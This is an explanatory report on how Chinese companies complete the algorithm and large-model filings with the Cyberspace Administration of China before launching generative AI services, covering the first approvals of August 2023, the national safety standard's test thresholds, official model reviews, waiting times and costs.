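# Chinese AI companies and the filing they must complete before launching generative AI

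## The two filings and how an application moves through them

A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot, image generator or similar generative AI service to the public in mainland China. This obligation dates from 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures on generative AI services came into force. In practice it usually means two filings, which lawyers together call dual filing (双备案). The algorithm filing (算法备案) dates from 2022 and is mostly paperwork. In the large-model filing (大模型备案), officials also test the model before it goes online. English-language writers often translate all of this as "registration", but that word better fits a third, lighter procedure (登记) for apps that call a model already on file.

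Nobody could work out the large-model filing from the published rules alone.

### What the rules require on paper

Chinese authorities have long used filings. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that people and companies file information on everything from construction projects and published books to the colour of a car. They usually give only basic information so that the government has a record, and the filing is traditionally not a licence.

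The algorithm rules of March 2022 followed the pattern. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Article 24 requires a provider to submit, within ten working days of starting a service, its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. Under Article 25, the CAC or its provincial office has thirty working days to grant the filing if the papers are complete or explain what is missing. The article mentions no other ground for refusal. Article 27 adds a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations" but gives no further detail. The filing duty applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that every later set of rules repeats.

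The next rules, in force from January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for text, images, sound and video made by algorithms. The definition in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) includes question-and-answer dialogue, so chatbots already fell under it. Article 19 extends the algorithm filing to deep synthesis providers and to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service. The search company Baidu filed its ERNIE model as both, once as a provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses. Before April 2023, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 85 percent of new filings concerned personalised recommendation or search and filtering, but within about a year the number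 of generative algorithms on file had grown more than tenfold.

Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) requires providers that meet the same legal test to carry out a security assessment under existing state provisions and to complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It does not require a second filing, an official test of the model, or approval before launch. Article 23 mentions licences, but only those that another law or administrative regulation already requires.

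### The filing that practice added

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, gives the fullest account of what happened instead. Bit Wise read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several unnamed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The lawyers described the algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. They said the large-model filing was much harder and that the authorities repeatedly tested the model.

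At first, companies had reason to be confused about which security assessments applied to them. A week after the Interim Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023) warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun, that the CAC, the police and the industry ministry each ran security assessments that might apply to a generative AI product, and that no detailed guidance for such products existed yet. That summer, some lawyers spoke of a "security assessment 2.0" because officials were falling back on a 2018 procedure for new technologies. By the time of Bit Wise's interviews, practitioners called it "large-model filing" instead, and the CAC was clearly the only agency in charge.

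The official terminology has been slower to settle. Bit Wise wrote that regulators did not use the new name, and that the only visible sign of a separate system was a separate list of completed filings on the CAC's website. Yet the same article quotes the CAC's director using the term 大模型备案 in August 2024, and Guangzhou uses it in a guide for companies. The overview of the Interim Measures in Han Kun's *汉坤专递* (2026) now describes the duty as a security assessment plus "generative AI service filing or registration", although the only filing Article 17 mentions is the algorithm filing.

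By August 2024 the CAC had published 1,919 filed deep synthesis algorithms, according to *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* (王 and 杨, Guantao law firm), while the large-model list had 190 entries. Many algorithms never need the heavier large-model filing, so the gap doesn't show how many applications fail.

### Who has to file

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Under Article 22, selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's model, counts as providing a service.

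The phrase "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization" is harder to interpret. It suggests a social network more than a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, and none of the three sets of rules defines it. Lawyers therefore use a list from 2018 provisions on security assessments, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreams, mini-programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

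Both law firms advise clients to read the test widely. For 解 and 赵 it may be enough that a service reaches, directly or indirectly, an open and unspecified audience, or that users can comment or post. 王 and 杨 go a little further: any information service for the public may qualify. The Han Kun note also works through some cases that a startup might hope to exclude:

- A product sold only to businesses can still count if the business customer puts it in front of the public, as with a customer-service bot.
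- A beta version can count once the number of testers is large enough. The note gives no figure.
- A company that wraps another firm's model in its own product can itself be a provider.

Industry insiders who spoke to Bit Wise also supported caution, and said that officials sometimes include products intended only for enterprise users in the filing requirement. Their view is useful because law firms sell compliance work and have little to lose by recommending caution.

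### One application, step by step

Suppose a startup in Guangzhou, Guangdong province, has trained its own model and wants to release it as a public chatbot app. It would typically begin with the algorithm filing, on the CAC's national website. Officials must check the company's details before the startup can enter information about the algorithm and the product. The online form requires more information than the 2022 rules specify. Sheehan found from the CAC's user manual that companies must state whether their input data contains biometric or personal information, and must list the open-source and self-built datasets behind the algorithm. The CAC publishes only a short description of how the algorithm works and keeps the rest private as possible trade secrets. If the startup also plans to supply its model to other firms, it makes another algorithm filing as a technical supporter. The legal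 limit for processing a filing is thirty working days, but 解 and 赵 reported in 2023 that it usually took two to three months because officials often ask for corrections.

A recommendation algorithm needs no further filing. A public chatbot must then complete the large-model filing, which goes through the provincial office of the CAC. The Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the documents for both procedures.

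| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Where it goes | The CAC's online filing system | The provincial office, then the national CAC |
| Main documents | Letter of commitment; statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security; algorithm security self-assessment report; text for publication | Filing form; security assessment report; model service agreement; privacy policy; data annotation rules; list of blocked keywords; evaluation test questions |
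| Access for officials | None listed | Test accounts; details of the API |

Bit Wise names five attachments to the large-model filing, which match this list except for the form itself and the privacy policy. In the security self-assessment report, the company describes how it checked the service. The service agreement sets the terms between the company and its users. The annotation rules are instructions for the people who label training data. The keyword list shows which terms the company intercepts, and the question set shows how it tests the model's answers. The form also requires a description of the algorithm, the training data and the way the company reviews content. A national standard now sets the safety requirements for such services. It took effect in November 2025, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English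 translation.

The startup gets the form by reporting to the provincial office. It then runs its internal evaluation, writes the documents and opens test accounts for the officials. The Guangzhou guide calls for two kinds of account, one with the company's additional moderation switched on and one without, presumably so testers can distinguish what the model produces by itself from what the filters catch.

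The provincial office reads the papers and runs security tests on the model. If either falls short, the startup revises the documents or adjusts the model to address the office's comments, then submits again. This can take several rounds, each with more fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model responds), until officials accept the model's behaviour. The prompts officials enter into the test accounts are not public. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the content of the answers would be the main concern. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which.

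Once the province is satisfied, it refers the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A model that fails at this level must go through the filing again, while one that passes receives a filing number and a place on the public list. The startup displays the number on its website or in its app, as Article 26 of the 2022 rules already required for algorithm filings. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, much like its dealings with ordinary online platforms.

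Other companies may go through a different sequence. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that companies start the large-model filing themselves, while others said that it always begins with a request from the CAC after the algorithm filing. In the Guangzhou guide, the company starts the filing. The CAC's public notices are consistent with the guide but don't settle who starts it. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that providers complete the procedures through their local offices, and a March 2026 notice, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), gave the same route.

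Accounts of what the provincial offices do also conflict. Some sources told Bit Wise that these offices test models, while others said they only pass the documents to Beijing. Guangdong's office clearly does test models, and Bit Wise speculated that practice may differ by province. The procedure also changed so often in 2024 that a company could not rely on another company's experience from three months earlier.

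### A record or a licence

Two scholars who looked at this process at about the same time reached nearly opposite conclusions. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote, in a passage that Bit Wise quotes, that according to lawyers many AI firms now only had to file their security assessments with local CAC offices, "instead of obtaining a license before launching public services". Sheehan wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that regulators had begun to treat the filing more like a licence, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. They disagree about whether the state mainly collects information about services that companies are free to launch, as Zhang's account implies, or decides which models the public may use, as Sheehan's does.

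The written rules support Zhang's view. The 2022 provisions allow a company to file after its service has started and require officials to accept complete paperwork, and Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers back to those provisions. Chinese legal scholars have not settled the matter. In the law journal article *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, 刘 (2025) describes the legal nature of the algorithm filing as disputed and argues for treating it as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that does not itself grant or remove rights. Another article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, argues that the authority's duty should be to receive the materials and review the procedure. Both articles are about what the law ought to recognise, so they are weak evidence of how officials handle chatbots in practice.

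Sheehan described how the process worked in practice in 2023, when companies and regulators went back and forth informally before a draft standard in October set out specific tests for a model to pass before filing. Later sources support him on this point. Zhang described an easing at the end of 2023, but the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise the following spring still reported official testing before launch. Under the Guangzhou guide, a model receives its filing number only after passing technical review at two levels.

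The two accounts may partly describe different views of the same process. In a province where the local office only forwards documents, the test would take place in Beijing, out of the company's sight, and the company's lawyer might well report that filing had become a matter of handing in papers. Nobody has published evidence that this explains the disagreement.

Refusals would help settle the question, but they are hard to find. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail the large-model filing, because it adjusts the model and tries again. The government publishes only successful filings, so no official count includes the companies that are still trying.

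## The first approvals of August 2023 and what a filing number is worth

The first chatbots to clear the new process opened to the public on the night of 30 August 2023, fifteen days after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu released Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, at about 11 p.m., according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), translated from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Other companies followed within hours.

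Fifteen days would have been very little time for the rounds of testing that lawyers later described. Baidu, at least, had applied much earlier. It told investors so in May, when the Interim Measures were still a draft.

### Eight organisations, or eleven

Five of the organisations were in Beijing and three in Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* named all eight. The last column shows what each organisation did or told the press at the time.

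| Organisation | City | Model or product | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Beijing | Ernie Bot | Opened its app and website to everyone |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Yunque, the model behind the Doubao chatbot | Opened its chatbot but did not answer reporters |
| Zhipu AI | Beijing | GLM | Confirmed approval and opened its chatbot |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing | Zidong Taichu | Had not launched, according to an unnamed source |
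| Baichuan | Beijing | Baichuan | Announced its filing and opened its website |
| SenseTime | Shanghai | SenseNova, the model behind SenseChat | Opened SenseChat |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | ABAB | Confirmed approval |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Shanghai | Intern | None reported |

Many readers saw a shorter list. Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* named four companies, and *China*, from the German broadcaster DW, mentioned three. Yicai, a Shanghai business outlet, reported eight models but listed seven.

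The confusion came mostly from how the news got out. Bit Wise explained that provincial offices announce completed filings and the national CAC compiles them later. The first national compilation did not appear until April 2024. The CAC did not respond to Bloomberg's questions that night (*Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models*, 2023), so reporters had to rely on unnamed sources and company statements. Jiang's four companies were those that had issued statements by early Thursday morning.

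Jiemian's *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* and DigiTimes' *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* both reported eleven approvals rather than eight, and DigiTimes included Tencent and Huawei. The voice-technology company iFlytek, which Pandaily had left out, also told China Daily that it was among the first to finish filing. Adding these three companies to the eight makes eleven. The three are based in Guangdong and Anhui, so the smaller figure probably covers only Beijing and Shanghai.

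### What the companies said, and what investors made of it

In the press reports, none of the companies described the tests or said how many attempts they had needed. Baidu said it was "thrilled" and promised a set of new AI apps. Baichuan, a startup founded that year by the creator of the search company Sogou, said it had completed its filing under the Interim Measures and invited the public to try its model for answering questions and writing text. SenseTime and Zhipu announced that they were dropping the "beta" or "invite-only" labels from their chatbots. MiniMax confirmed to Bloomberg that it had government approval.

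Baidu's shares rose as much as 4.8 percent during trading in Hong Kong, and SenseTime's as much as 7.3 percent. DW put Baidu's gain on the Thursday at 3.2 percent. Thomas Chong, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the approval "a positive surprise to the Street". Investors already knew that Baidu had applied, so the one-day rise mostly reflects the timing of the news. Still, they received the approval better than Ernie Bot's unveiling on 16 March, when disappointed investors wiped $3 billion off Baidu's value (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*).

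### Baidu's five months of waiting

After unveiling Ernie Bot in March, Baidu offered it by invitation only. On 16 May its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the authorities had to examine and clear anything new before a company could release it widely. "We have applied for review and approval of Ernie Bot," he said, according to AlphaStreet's *Baidu Inc (BIDU) Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). TechNode (2023) also reported the application. Li was describing something more like a licence than a record, three months before the Interim Measures took effect.

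Li argued that early involvement by regulators would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that Baidu had an advantage because it had run a search engine under Chinese rules for more than twenty years. The argument has some substance, since a company that already filters search results has staff and systems that a startup would still need. But Li also had an incentive to tell investors this, because Baidu's product was delayed.

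On 20 June the CAC published a list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms that had completed the older algorithm filing. Ernie Bot was on the list, according to KrASIA, but Baidu could not open the chatbot to the general public for another ten weeks, even though it had completed the only filing that Article 17 would mention. This is the clearest example of dual filing with a named company and specific dates.

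The Interim Measures were in force by the next earnings call, on 22 August, and an analyst asked Li whether that meant authorisation was imminent. Li replied that Baidu was "still waiting for the green light" to use Ernie Bot widely in consumer apps and that he had no exact date, according to Statementdog's transcript, *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2023). He was optimistic, though, and called the final rules more favourable to innovation than the April draft. Ernie Bot opened eight days later.

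The wait also delayed the wider release of Ernie Bot in other Baidu products. The company was testing it in its search engine and in Wenku, a document-sharing platform with more than 100 million monthly users. Li told investors that people who tried the Wenku assistant had doubled the time they spent on the platform, and that he expected it to attract more paying users after a large-scale release.

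Li said on the same call that tens of thousands of cloud customers were already testing Ernie Bot. Bloomberg reported that such enterprise services received less government scrutiny than consumer products, and Bit Wise later found the same difference. A developer without clearance could therefore still find business customers, but it could not easily reach the mass market.

When Ernie Bot opened, Baidu put a "dialogue" button above its search results so that anyone could start a chat. Li said that hundreds of millions of internet users would provide "massive" real-world feedback, which would improve the underlying model and let Baidu update the chatbot much faster. According to Yicai, companies could test their models only with small groups before approval. Baidu's cloud customers had already been giving it feedback, though, so the opening added a larger and more varied group of users. Li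 made his forecast on launch day and gave no figure for how much the extra feedback would help.

The delay hurt Baidu less against its domestic rivals, most of which had also been waiting, than against foreign competitors. MERICS, a German research institute on China, blamed heavy regulatory requirements for Chinese models' late start against ChatGPT in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. ChatGPT was not legally available in China, but some users in Jiang's article said they were content to keep reaching it through virtual private networks.

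### Alibaba, two weeks later

Alibaba introduced its model, Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023. On 31 August its cloud unit told China Daily that it had applied for approval and was waiting to launch. The unit expected "relevant local departments" to release the first list of approved companies within a week.

Tongyi Qianwen opened to the public on 13 September. Alibaba Cloud said the launch followed approval of its filing, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). The approval therefore came in the thirteen days after 31 August, but no published statement gives the exact day. Alibaba wrote on the messaging platform WeChat that it wanted to "let every ordinary person and enterprise benefit from LLMs" (large language models), according to *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to public* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

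The company also described itself as part of the first batch. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen-VL Officially Opens to the Whole Society Today* repeated this but named a different Alibaba model. Alibaba is not on the list of eight, and it is based in Zhejiang, outside the two cities on that list. Its claim could still be true if the "first batch" was a national group that provinces announced at different times.

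Alibaba and Baidu each took roughly five months from unveiling a model to opening it to the public. Alibaba also had business users in the meantime. More than 200,000 companies and organisations applied to test its model within a month, by its own count. The phone maker Oppo and Zhejiang University were among those working with it.

### What happens without a number

Smaller developers got an early warning on 31 July 2023, when a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to 解 and 赵's client note. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. It cited the deep synthesis rules and mentioned a licence from the industry ministry.

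The removals came two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, so they cannot have been a penalty for missing the filing those measures introduced. They show that a private company may act on its own reading of the rules before any official orders a particular app to close. For a startup that gets most of its downloads from one store, removal from that store has much the same effect as an official order.

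App stores now have a more formal role in enforcement. Lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners wrote in the guide *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) that stores must verify compliance before they list a service. They were discussing AI companions, which also need a CAC security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users. Xinhua reported in April 2025 that a launched service must display its number, with the name of the model, in a prominent place or on the product details page. A store, customer or competitor can therefore easily see if the number is missing.

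In the first half of 2024, regulators in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a filing and ordered them to stop immediately. They did the same to a small studio that offered a ChatGPT service without a security assessment. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide by the law firm Guantao for companies that use large models, cites these cases as examples of penalties for missing filings. The targets were obscure, and none was a major model developer.

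Penalties for unlawful content are separate from penalties for failing to file, though lawyers often discuss them together. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services in sweeps, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Their example is the founder of the AI service Alien Chat, whom prosecutors have charged over pornographic material that the AI generated. That case is weak evidence of the risk to a company whose only fault is a missing filing. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October 2026 that enforcement had intensified, but attributed this to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, either of which a company with a filing number could still break.

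A missing number can also make it harder to raise money. In *AI企业出海（二）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun for AI companies expanding abroad, 刘, 段 and colleagues (2026) put business permits first among the things that investors' lawyers examine. They call the large-model filing the "identity card" of a generative AI service and tell companies that need both filings to make sure they have completed them. They warn that a serious gap anywhere in a company's compliance can obstruct a funding deal or later affect its efforts to go public.

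The warning comes from lawyers who sell this work, and they name no deal that collapsed over a missing filing. It is still plausible, because an investor would be paying for a product that regulators could order offline. A company that has a filing number can also still face questions from regulators. When Zhipu sought a stock market listing, the securities regulator asked about the scale of its training data and whether the data came from lawful sources.

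Some local governments pay companies for completing a filing. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offered one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

### Whether the first companies kept their lead

36Kr's reporters expected the August batch to gain a first-mover advantage, and Ernie Bot started well, passing one million users on its first day and topping the download chart in China's iPhone app store. Fortune (2023) reported in October that established apps such as Tencent's WeChat had soon overtaken it. But WeChat is mainly a messaging app, so its return to the top is weak evidence of how Ernie Bot was doing against other chatbots.

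The launch also produced no obvious jump in sales. Baidu's revenue grew 6 percent year on year in the third quarter, according to Fortune (2023), down from 15 percent in the second. Ernie Bot had been fully open for only the last month of that quarter, and most of Baidu's money came from advertising, so these figures are a poor test of what approval was worth.

How quickly competitors were approved is better evidence, because any exclusivity the first companies had ended within months. Alibaba was approved less than two weeks after them. Ye reported in *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* that regulators had approved more than 40 models by late January 2024, and that the fourth batch included the phone maker Xiaomi and the startup 01.AI.

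Zhipu and MiniMax are the best evidence that filing early brings a lasting benefit. Qian found that both filed models nearly a year before other startups, and both have since listed in Hong Kong. That comparison probably uses the older algorithm filings, because Baichuan cleared the large-model filing at the same time as Zhipu and MiniMax, and 01.AI followed within five months. Qian reads the early filings as a sign of technical readiness and skill with regulators, which could explain the two companies' later success even if filing early gave them no advantage.

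DeepSeek, the strongest counterexample, was not in the August 2023 batch, yet in early 2025 it released a model that matched leading Western systems. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted the public records in both filing systems as of April 2025 and found 66 for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, 24 for Baidu, 14 for Zhipu and only three for DeepSeek. Companies with more apps and subsidiaries file more often, so having many filings does not indicate technical leadership. Qian's data show a surge of newly deployed services about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which fits reports that companies were rushing to build on it. By then, many of the companies that had filed before DeepSeek were competing with it, and others were using its model in their own products.

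## What companies prepare, how long they wait and what it costs

Before a company submits a large-model filing, it has to test its training data and its model and write up the results. The main reference for this work is the national safety standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, so companies that filed in 2024 were already working from an earlier version of the requirements.

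### The tests a company runs on itself

The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", a heading that covers incitement to subvert the state but also pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and bad answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

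The company first samples each website, data supplier or open dataset, and must not collect from any where more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters all the data and checks what is left. It also tests the finished model with questions. The last column of this table gives each pass mark as a count for the smallest sample suggested in the standard.

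| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | What that allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | 96 percent acceptable | 160 bad items |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable | 2,000 bad items, if the full dataset has one million |
| Model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90 percent safe | 100 unsafe answers |
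| Model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent safe | 100 unsafe answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent | 15 refused |

The checks on training data are stricter than the screening of sources. A website with 4.5 percent bad material passes the screening, but unless the company filters the data first, a sample of 4,000 items from it would contain about 180 bad ones and fail. The company also draws 4,000 items to check for personal information and 4,000 more to check for sensitive personal information. The data fails if even one item containing such information lacks the person's consent or another legal basis.

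The company must also write the test questions and compile a list of blocked keywords. The list needs at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has to decide how to fill the other 7,500. It should update the list at least once a week. The main bank of test questions needs at least 2,000 entries, and the two banks for refusals need at least 500 each. The company should update all three banks every month.

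The 5 percent limit for sources and the 90 percent mark for safe answers are requirements in the main text of the standard, while the sample sizes and the other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". But the introduction says that the document supports the management of filings, so ignoring the appendix would be risky. CSET's translators consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

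The 90 percent mark applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so a company can't reach it by blocking bad ones. But a model that gives 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 deliberately difficult questions still passes, and the company relies on filters to catch such answers once the service is live.

Some applicants helped draft these rules, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, iFlytek, 01.AI and MiniMax. Unlike small startups outside the group, they knew what the rules would require before the text was public.

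### When officials test the model

On 17 July 2024 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people involved in the process, reported that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba and the startups Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review of their models. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes much of the article in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Officials asked each model a long series of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety processes, according to NBC Chicago's *Socialist AI*, which carries CNBC's summary of the same article.

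An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who asked not to be named, gave the most detailed account. A special CAC team "came to our office and sat in our conference room to do the audit", the employee said. The model failed for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so the company asked other companies what they had done and adjusted the model partly by guesswork. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

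This is one anonymous person's experience, and it differs from the procedure in the Guangzhou guide, in which officials use test accounts and send the company comments. The Hangzhou company apparently received few comments. But the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise that spring also described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment, and Bit Wise thought some companies might repeat this cycle for a long time.

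A company could do well on its own tests and still fail the officials' test without knowing why. It can compare the number of unsafe answers its model gives with a published threshold, but officials do not publish the questions they ask or the score they require.

The limit on refusals makes the test harder. Staff at firms that help technology companies through the process told the Financial Times that the CAC restricts how many questions a model may decline, and the newspaper put the limit at 5 percent. The current standard applies that limit only to the bank of questions a model should answer. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the other bank, which it should not answer. The questions it should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs".

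A company therefore has to train its model to tell acceptable questions about Chinese history from forbidden ones and to answer the acceptable ones in an acceptable way, because a chatbot that refuses everything political won't pass. Engineers and industry insiders told the Financial Times that this was more complicated because Chinese models still learned from a large amount of English-language material. An AI expert working on a chatbot said it was difficult to prevent a model from ever producing harmful content, so developers add a layer that replaces problematic answers in real time. That layer protects the live service but doesn't help the company reach the 90 percent mark.

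ByteDance, Alibaba and 01.AI had cleared the large-model filing at least five months before the article appeared. The newspaper's sources may have been describing those earlier reviews, or officials may have been testing newer products from the same companies.

### How long companies wait

The available figures refer to different filings and come from sources of very different quality.

| Source | Date | Filing | Time |
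|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules (official limit) | 2022 | Algorithm filing | 30 working days, once the papers are complete |
| 解 and 赵 (lawyers) | 2023 | Algorithm filing | Usually two to three months |
| Interim Measures (official rules) | 2023 | Large-model filing | No limit, because the rules do not mention this filing |
| Hangzhou employee, quoted by Language Log | July 2024 | Official model review, apparently the large-model filing | "Months", including one failed attempt |
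| Qian (analyst) | Records to November 2025 | Models that a company trained or fine-tuned | Usually two to five months |
| Qian (analyst) | Records to November 2025 | Services that use an existing model unchanged | Usually two to three months |

Thirty working days is about six weeks, so by the lawyers' estimate even the easier filing took longer than the official limit suggests.

A company that finished the algorithm filing before starting the large-model filing would wait four to eight months in total if each took as long as the table shows. This total is rough because the lawyers' estimate dates from 2023 and the two filings may overlap. The total also leaves out the months a company may spend on its own tests, since Qian notes that a model has to be fully developed before the company can submit it. Baidu's wait of at least fifteen weeks in 2023 falls within Qian's range.

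Qian's figures are probably the best available for recent filings, but they are an analyst's summary of what is typical. She doesn't say how many cases they are based on, and she warns that individual waits vary a good deal. The figures are at least consistent with one pattern in her data, a rise in filings of newly developed models about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That gap would leave time for a few months of development followed by a few months of review.

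Any average based on published filings will also understate the wait, because it leaves out companies that are still waiting. An estimate by 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise, gives a rough idea of how many there were. It put the number of large models in China in May 2024 at 305, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing, leaving roughly 168 that had not. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Even if none of those 60 had completed the filing, more than 100 other unfiled models remained, though some of their developers may not have applied either.

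The CAC's workload may have caused some of the delay. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of filings, so a company could have waited weeks even if its model had no problems.

### What the process costs

There is no reliable average cost for a filing. Judging by the requirements, the largest expenses are probably staff and delay.

The standard requires a company to train and examine the workers who label its data, and no one may review an item they labeled. A reviewer must approve every item of safety training data, while ordinary training data needs only spot checks. The company must also put someone in charge of intellectual property and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Much of this work and the weekly and monthly updates continue after launch, so a company that budgets only for the application will underestimate the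 cost.

The checking need not be expensive. For a text model, people must read at least 5,600 items to check safety and refusals: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. Assuming one minute per item, one person could finish in a little over two working weeks. A company that trains on text, images, audio and video would need to check 16,000 items of training data instead of 4,000. Failing would probably cost more than checking, because each failure means further fine-tuning and another set of tests.

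Many companies also pay outside advisers, such as lawyers and the specialist firms whose staff spoke to the Financial Times. Such firms are a poor source for costs, because their advertised prices show what they would like to charge for a package of services and leave out what the client spends on its own staff and computing.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because no company has a record of what it would have earned without it. MiniMax has given investors one helpful figure, though for a different kind of interruption. In December 2024 Apple removed an earlier version of Talkie, MiniMax's AI entertainment app for users outside China, from its App Store in certain jurisdictions for about two months. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, or roughly a million over sixty days. MiniMax said that Apple gave no reason and that, as far as it knew, the app had done nothing illegal.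 The removal had no reported connection with the CAC. A Chinese filing can easily take two months, though, and a new app that cannot launch during that time loses all its downloads in China, whereas Talkie lost only some.

Local rewards offset part of the cost. The highest reward per filing, 5 million yuan (about $715,000), is more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on at least 10 billion tokens (small pieces of text), though Qian lists this separately from the rewards per filing. She concludes that rewards of 1 million to 5 million yuan can influence where a company operates and whether it prioritizes filing. A reward of 5 million yuan might cover the whole process for a startup with almost no revenue, but it matters much less to a company with large sales. MiniMax's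 revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $53.4 million, so 5 million yuan was worth less than four days of sales.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Unlike most Chinese AI startups, Zhipu and MiniMax had to describe their regulatory risks when they applied to list in Hong Kong. The companies made these statements under their own names, and a misleading one could have legal consequences. But lawyers draft them and try to list everything that could go wrong, so a warning is weak evidence that the company had run into the problem.

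Zhipu told investors that providers of public generative AI services must "apply for" a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The Interim Measures require providers to carry out the assessment, not to apply for it. This may only be a difference in English wording, but Zhipu's version is closer to what lawyers say happens in practice. The company also warned that the CAC and other agencies might issue new rules or reinterpret existing ones. It said it could not promise that regulators would always consider its compliance measures sufficient, and that failing to comply could have significant legal, financial and operational consequences.

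That warning is mainly about the future, and it suggests that even a company approved in the first group did not consider the matter settled. It includes no waiting time or cost.

MiniMax focused on content, saying that it took measures to identify and restrict prohibited material but could not guarantee that it would catch all of it in time. This is realistic under a standard that tolerates some unsafe answers from the model itself, so a company with a filing number still risks a penalty for what its chatbot produces.

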